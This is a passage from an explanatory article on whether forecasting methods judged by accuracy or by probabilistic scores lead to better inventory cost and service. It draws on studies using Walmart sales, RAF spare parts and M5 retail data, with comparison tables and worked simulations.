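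The cost-based weights fell short of the 95% service target because they lowered costs by reducing stock. Weights based on the logarithmic score led to the least stock of any combination, but to more lost sales than most. Wang and colleagues considered equal weights the most reliable way to balance stock against lost sales.

The strength of the trade-off they found between forecasting and inventory performance depends on the score used to judge the forecasts. For the nine individual methods, the ranking by cost at the 95% target has a correlation of 0.65 with the ranking by ranked probability score and −0.78 with the ranking by logarithmic score. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. Exponential smoothing and ARIMA had the lowest costs at that target but the two worst logarithmic scores.

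Part of this conflict probably comes from how the researchers built the distributions. They used 99 quantiles, so a forecast gave no probability to demand above its own 99% quantile. Demand above that level worsens the logarithmic score severely, but it barely affects the ranked probability score if the excess is small. Averaging nine forecasts largely avoids the problem, because the average gives an outcome some probability if any of the nine does. The combinations' logarithmic scores are all below 2.3, while the best individual method scores 2.96.

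### Walmart sales and aircraft parts

In June 2026, Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on the Walmart series and on 5,000 RAF parts. They combined only four methods: a Poisson model, a negative binomial model, the Willemain bootstrap and a second bootstrap that draws past intervals between demands as well as past quantities. For Walmart, they set the weights on 56 days of sales and tested on the next 28 days. For the RAF parts, they set the weights on six months of demand and tested on the next six months.

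They also looked for weights that do well on both the ranked probability score and cost. A program searches for combinations of weights that no other combination beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. It then picks the one closest to an ideal point that has the lowest value of both measures. These are the compromise weights in the table. Costs in the table are comparable only within a column.

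| Method | Walmart, 80% | Walmart, 90% | Walmart, 95% | RAF, 80% | RAF, 90% | RAF, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights by RPS | 65.5 | 93.9 | 124.9 | 36.2 | 73.8 | 132.5 |
| Weights by cost | 65.2 | 92.3 | 121.6 | 32.2 | 72.4 | 135.9 |
| Compromise weights | 65.4 | 92.4 | 122.3 | 33.9 | 72.7 | 134.4 |
| Equal weights | 65.6 | 93.9 | 124.5 | 35.5 | 73.1 | 132.7 |
| Poisson | 64.6 | 93.9 | 129.1 | 37.8 | 72.1 | 135.1 |
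| Negative binomial | 67.1 | 97.5 | 132.4 | 31.5 | 70.9 | 136.8 |
| Willemain bootstrap | 73.5 | 104.7 | 139.7 | 30.8 | 73.5 | 137.6 |
| Second bootstrap | 70.3 | 100.5 | 132.5 | 35.6 | 87.7 | 161.3 |

On the Walmart data, choosing weights by cost again led to lower costs than choosing them by the ranked probability score, by 0.5% to 2.6%. On the RAF parts, costs were 11% lower at the 80% target and 2% lower at 90%, but 2.5% higher at 95%.

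A lack of data could explain this reversal. In six months, demand for a part should exceed a correct 95% quantile 0.3 times on average. For most parts, the cheapest weights over those months are those that led to the least stock. The ranked probability score uses every month, including those with little or no demand, so it provides more evidence about which method describes the part well. A score for the whole distribution can therefore lead to a better upper quantile when the record is too short to judge that quantile directly. The difference is small, though, and the paper does not test whether it could be due to chance.

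The cheapest method for the RAF parts also depends on the cost ratio. The Willemain bootstrap is cheapest at the 80% target, the negative binomial at 90%, and the combination weighted by the ranked probability score at 95%. At 80%, the bootstrap is cheapest because it stocks almost nothing, with a surplus of 0.2 units and a shortage of 7.6. Zero is usually the right 80% quantile for a single month of RAF demand, but not for a long lead time, so the 80% results are of little use for real spare-parts decisions.

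The next table gives the scores and service at the 95% target. Surplus and shortage are in units.

| Method | Walmart RPS | Walmart surplus | Walmart shortage | RAF RPS | RAF surplus | RAF shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights by RPS | 1.16 | 82.3 | 2.24 | 1.54 | 39.9 | 4.87 |
| Weights by cost | 1.75 | 77.6 | 2.31 | 1.81 | 34.1 | 5.36 |
| Compromise weights | 1.14 | 79.3 | 2.26 | 1.58 | 34.6 | 5.25 |
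| Equal weights | 1.19 | 91.4 | 1.75 | 1.68 | 52.3 | 4.23 |
| Poisson | 1.13 | 61.2 | 3.58 | 2.04 | 17.5 | 6.19 |
| Negative binomial | 1.24 | 99.1 | 1.75 | 1.80 | 39.1 | 5.14 |
| Willemain bootstrap | 1.34 | 110.4 | 1.54 | 1.81 | 63.8 | 3.88 |
| Second bootstrap | 1.18 | 97.0 | 1.87 | 1.76 | 104.4 | 3.00 |

Choosing weights by cost made the rest of the forecast distribution less accurate. On the Walmart data, the ranked probability score rose to 1.75, worse than that of any single method. The compromise weights kept the score at 1.14 and raised the cost by only 0.5%. In the test, they also had a better ranked probability score than the weights chosen for that score alone, which suggests that 56 days are too few to choose the weights reliably.

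Wang and colleagues prefer the compromise because of its average rank on four measures: the ranked probability score, cost, surplus and shortage. But cost already consists of surplus and shortage, so the average counts stock performance more than once. For a firm that knows its costs, a simpler reason to like the compromise is that it stays close to the lowest cost and still provides a usable distribution. The cost rankings changed little when the true shortage cost was up to 20% above or below the value used to set the weights.

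A firm that wants one method instead of a combination could choose by the ranked probability score alone. On the Walmart data it would pick the Poisson model, which was also the cheapest of the four at every target. On the RAF parts it would pick the second bootstrap and pay 16% to 24% more than with the cheapest method, by far the largest penalty for scoring the whole distribution in either study. But the cheapest method is known only in hindsight. A firm choosing by pinball loss on earlier months could also have picked the wrong method, and the paper does not report how often that would happen.

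### Lead times and lost sales

In a fuller simulation, unsold stock carries over and orders take time to arrive. Each period, the program adds any delivery that is due, subtracts demand, records surplus and shortage, updates the forecast and orders enough to reach the new target. It must also specify whether customers who find the shelf empty wait for the next delivery (backorders) or go elsewhere (lost sales).

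Suppose the target is always four units, and an order placed at the end of one period arrives two periods later, at the start of the day. The planner begins with four units and nothing on order.

| Period | Demand | Backorders: stock at start | Backorders: left over | Backorders: new order | Lost sales: stock at start | Lost sales: left over | Lost sales: new order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
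| 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Both simulations use the same forecast and target, fall two units short in period 2, and have a fill rate of 75%. With backorders, two of the three units that arrive in period 3 go to waiting customers. With lost sales, all three stay on the shelf, so total surplus over the four periods is six units instead of four.

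*Deep Inventory Management* (2022) notes that order-up-to rules implicitly assume that customers wait during the lead time. *SabreAgent* (2026) proves that the textbook rule orders too much when they don't. In one example, four units are on hand or on order after period 1, and customers demand three over the next two periods. Under the rule, one unit should remain, but two of the three sales are lost, so three units remain. The error equals the sales lost while the order was on its way. A forecast that is too low can therefore look better in a lost-sales simulation than in one with backorders, because it partly offsets the rule's excess.

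The choice between modeling lost sales and backorders also changes what a cost ratio means. A lost sale costs the firm once, but many backorder simulations count the shortage cost again for every period that a customer waits. With a six-month lead time, a shortage cost of 19 per unit could add up to several times that amount.

Leaving out lost sales may make a negligible difference when stockouts are short. The simulation in *Safety stock calculation with heteroscedastic, autocorrelated and heavy-tailed forecast errors* does not model lost sales from long shortages, which the paper considers reasonable because the average stockout lasted less than two days. That reasoning does not apply to spare parts with long lead times.

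To compare forecasts, a simulation has to replay demand that actually occurred. The retailer Zalando (2026) describes a system that instead draws weekly demand from its own probabilistic forecast, simulates 12 weeks, and searches for the reorder point and order size with the lowest cost. This is a sensible way to choose an ordering rule, but it can't show whether the forecast is good, because a forecast that understates high demand would also generate too few weeks of high demand in the simulation.

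Multi-period simulations also show the cost of unstable forecasts, which ordinary forecast scores don't measure. Under an order-up-to policy, each order equals the last period's demand plus any change in the target. If a customer buys two units and the new forecast raises the target by three, the planner orders five. Forecasts that swing from period to period therefore make orders swing too, which is expensive for the supplier and warehouse.

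### Comparing methods at equal stock

As the bootstrap comparison showed, a method can always raise service by recommending more stock, so comparing service alone can rank a worse forecast above a better one. For the example part, a forecast that wrongly puts the 95% quantile at five units gives a fill rate of 100%, compared with 93.9% for the correct forecast.

Researchers run each method at several service targets, such as 90%, 95% and 99%, and draw a curve of service against stock. Petropoulos, Wang and Disney (2019), in *The inventory performance of forecasting methods*, explain that a vertical line through the chart shows which method gives the best service for the same holding cost, and a horizontal line shows which needs the least stock for the same service. If two curves cross, the better method depends on the firm's target.

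Wang and colleagues' 2026 tables allow a rough version of this. At the 95% target on the Walmart data, equal weights led to less surplus and fewer missing units than the negative binomial or the second bootstrap, so they were better at any cost ratio. On the RAF parts, weights chosen by the ranked probability score led to about the same surplus as the negative binomial and 5% fewer missing units. Compared with weights chosen by cost, weights chosen by score led to 17% more surplus but 9% fewer missing units on the RAF parts, so a firm's preference between them depends on its costs.

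Unlike the scores in earlier sections, these curves measure only how well a method divides stock among items and over time. If a firm stocks a single part to a fixed level, four units give the same service whatever forecast produced that number, so every method lies on the same curve. In the budget example above, three units saved 17.0 or 15.0 depending on how the planner split them between two parts.

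A method can therefore have a good curve and still miss its target. If all its stock levels are two-thirds of what they should be, for instance, a manager who asks for 95% service will get less, so some studies also plot the gap between the target and the service achieved. A firm can tolerate such a gap if it can adjust its targets after seeing the results, but not if it sets a new item's stock straight from the forecast.

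### Thirty-eight methods and 20,330 orders

The largest recent comparison, by Chin and colleagues (September 2026), tested 38 forecasting methods on a logistics company's spare parts. For the main result, they replayed 20,330 real orders and counted how many the company could fill completely. This measure is demanding because an order for five parts, each with an independent 90% chance of being in stock, has only a 59% chance of being filled. In the simulation, an order that the company can't fill completely uses no stock and is not held for later. Most of their other experiments instead measure service for each part, as the share of months with demand in which stock covered all of that demand.

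The more accurate methods tended to give worse service. The rank correlation between accuracy and the share of complete orders was −0.555, with a 95% interval from −0.78 to −0.26. It was negative at every target from 70% to 95%. Many of the 38 methods are similar, such as three kinds of moving average, but keeping only one method from each of eight families strengthened the correlation to −0.88.

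The table shows eight of the methods. Error is a method's average error for six months of demand, relative to that of a simple three-month average. The naive method repeats the last month's demand. TSB is a variant of Croston's method that lowers the forecast when demand stops, and Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM and Moirai are foundation models.

| Method | Error | Stock relative to naive | Orders filled completely |
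|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted moving average | 0.80 | 0.96 | 55.8% |
| Chronos-Bolt (small) | 0.90 | 0.54 | 56.7% |
| TimesFM | 1.04 | 0.37 | 54.4% |
| Naive | 1.15 | 1.00 | 62.7% |
| TSB | 1.51 | 1.22 | 79.3% |
| Moirai | 3.32 | 1.38 | 71.9% |
| Croston | 3.38 | 1.42 | 85.8% |
| ADIDA | 3.55 | 1.49 | 90.6% |

Much of the difference in service comes from how much stock each method holds. ADIDA fills the most orders of these eight methods, but it holds four times as much stock as TimesFM. TimesFM looks very good against a method with similar service, nearly matching the weighted moving average with less than 40% of the stock. Croston's method and Moirai hold similar stock, but Croston's method fills 14 percentage points more orders. These comparisons are more useful to a planner than the overall correlation, in which a method with little stock and low service simply looks bad.

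Chin and colleagues attribute the correlation to bias. Over 12 months, Croston's method overforecast a sample of parts by 8.9 units on average, and TimesFM underforecast them by 8.3. All methods used the normal formula with the same safety factor, so raising a forecast by half a unit per month raises the target by 3.5 units over the seven-month protection period. Measures based on absolute error favour low forecasts when demand is mostly zero (see the section on scoring distributions). A firm that chooses a forecasting method for its low absolute error and then uses the normal formula can therefore expect to hold too little stock.

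They also multiplied TimesFM's forecasts for 500 parts by a constant. The most accurate version was 25% lower than the original and gave worse service. Raising the forecasts by 39%, which nearly removed the bias, increased the average share of months with demand fully met from 63.6% to 67.7%, but needed 76% more stock.

The correlation weakens when each method can have its own safety factor. With the factor that minimises each method's cost, it is −0.278, which could be due to chance (p = 0.09). With the factor that gives each method its best service, it is −0.384. Service also depends on the starting conditions, because the simulation begins with the full target on the shelf and nothing on order, and the test data cover only 12 months. With a six-month lead time, no order placed during the test arrives until month seven, so the first stock target largely determines service in the first six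 months.

This study does not compare distributions with quantiles. Its main results use point forecasts and a normal formula, so they show how point accuracy and bias relate to service. Chin and colleagues also reran the simulation with stock set at a quantile of each method's distribution of lead-time demand. At an 80% target, the correlation between accuracy and the months in which demand was fully met strengthened from −0.59 to −0.70. But they still measured accuracy by the error of the point forecast and did not rank the methods by the ranked probability score or pinball loss, which might have predicted service much better.

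One of their smaller experiments compares a distribution with a corrected point forecast. They changed how the foundation model Chronos-2 scales its input, so that it no longer centres each series on an average dominated by zeros. The model's error rose from 0.83 to 0.95, but the bias almost disappeared, and the share of complete orders rose from 54% to 63%. They also built a hurdle model that forecasts a full distribution, and stocked to its quantiles. When both methods met demand fully in 85% of months, the hurdle model needed about 1.6 times as much stock as the corrected point forecast.

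The hurdle model's poor result does not show that distributions in general perform poorly. At a 70% target, the model put the quantile at zero for 61% of parts, which left them without stock, and its demand sizes came from the same foundation model. Chin and colleagues say the experiment does not separate the effects of the distribution's mean, spread and shape.

### Retail data and older studies

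The RAF and M5 data contain no multi-part orders, so Chin and colleagues measured service by the months in which demand was fully met. The correlation between accuracy and service was weaker for the RAF parts (−0.173) and positive for a sample of the M5 data (0.359). About 5% of the monthly M5 totals they used were zero in the test period, compared with about 60% of the daily sales figures used by Wang and colleagues. Whether demand for these products is intermittent depends on how often a store orders, so a study's conclusion about "retail" depends on the ordering interval it simulates.

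Theodorou and colleagues applied quantile forecasts to the M5 data, using an order-up-to policy and costs for holding, ordering and lost sales. Forecast accuracy mattered more when the holding cost was similar to or higher than the cost of a lost sale. When lost sales cost more, the most accurate method was not always the best choice, especially with short lead times, frequent reviews and intermittent demand.

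Under the pinball loss, if a surplus unit and a missing unit cost the same, the critical ratio is 0.5 and the single-period cost is proportional to the absolute error, so the usual accuracy measure is also the right stock measure. As lost sales become more expensive, the target moves to a higher quantile and the absolute error tracks cost less closely. Most firms with high service targets are in this position. The positive correlation on monthly retail data and the negative one on spare parts therefore need not contradict each other.

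In tests on artificial demand for spare parts, *Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs* (2026) also found that the most accurate point forecasts did not always lead to the lowest cost. Two machine-learning methods, XGBoost and random forests, had the smallest errors, but Croston's method and its variants could be considerably cheaper.

Older studies had found that the ranking of methods depends on the demand and the target. Spiliotis, Makridakis and colleagues (2021), in *Product sales probabilistic forecasting*, concluded from the M5 data that the best method depends on the quantile and the type of series. Simple quantiles of past data gave better inventory performance than more sophisticated methods.

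The M3 competition's monthly industry data are much smoother. Petropoulos and his colleagues simulated 334 of these series with backorders and lead times of one to 12 months. MAPA, a method that combines forecasts made at several time scales, ranked first or second on the two accuracy measures and was among the best on stock. Repeating the last value did poorly on both accuracy and stock. Its forecasts of 12-month demand changed far more from month to month, with a variance 88 times that of demand, compared with 11 times for MAPA. On such data, a planner who chose a method by its accuracy would have done fairly well on stock.

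In *Optimising forecasting models for inventory planning*, Kourentzes, Trapero and Barrow (2019) tuned the forecast inside the simulation, using 229 cleaning and hygiene products from a British manufacturer. They ran exponential smoothing with many combinations of smoothing parameter and starting level, simulated past stock for each, and kept the combination that brought the cycle service level closest to its target. The standard approach keeps the combination with the smallest squared error.

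On the following year's sales, with lost sales and lead times of three and five weeks, the tuned forecasts had larger errors. For total demand over three weeks, the error was 9% higher at the 90% and 95% targets and 16% higher at 99%. But bias fell by between 25% and 62%, service came closer to its target, and the tuned forecasts traded off stock against shortages better than every version tuned on squared error. The tuning was harder because there were many local optima, so the program had to start from several points.

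This shows that matching the forecast to the stock decision can help even when the stock formula is the usual one based on the normal distribution. But the alternatives Kourentzes and colleagues tested were all measures of squared error. They did not tune a model on the ranked probability score or the pinball loss, so their gain can't be credited to the upper quantile rather than the whole distribution.

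### The comparison nobody has run

Only the two studies by Wang and colleagues isolate the choice between scoring the distribution and scoring an upper quantile. They compare the two as ways to set the weights of a forecast combination, in a simulation with no lead time and no leftover stock. They also judge the results by the same quantile loss used to train one of the two methods. In the 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the single-period setting limits what they can conclude about more complex systems.

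A fuller test would start from one set of forecasts of total demand over the protection period. Researchers would choose a method, or weights, twice on the same past data, once by the ranked probability score and once by the pinball loss. They would then simulate both choices on later demand, with real lead times and lost sales, and compare them at equal stock. They would also have to vary the record length, since the RAF results suggest that the pinball loss loses its advantage when high demand is rare.

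Suitable rules already exist in the VN2 Inventory Planning Challenge, which *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (Szabłowski, 2026) describes. Entrants placed weekly orders for 599 combinations of store and product. An order placed at the end of one week became available at the start of the third week after it. Each unit of unmet demand was lost and cost 1.0, and each unit left at the end of a week cost 0.2. All entrants began with the same stock and faced the same demand, so their costs in the first two weeks were the same.

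Szabłowski won the contest by forecasting a single number for each of the next three weeks, rather than a distribution or a quantile. His model, based on boosted trees, treated weeks without stock as missing data rather than zero demand. A separate rule projected the stock to the delivery week and set a target that weighed shortage against holding costs. The contest lasted only six rounds of orders, and a shortage cost five times the holding cost implies a single-period target of about 83%, lower than most spare-parts targets. Still, it is a rare case in which forecasts were judged by the simulated inventory costs they led to, and a good ordering rule made up for the missing distribution.
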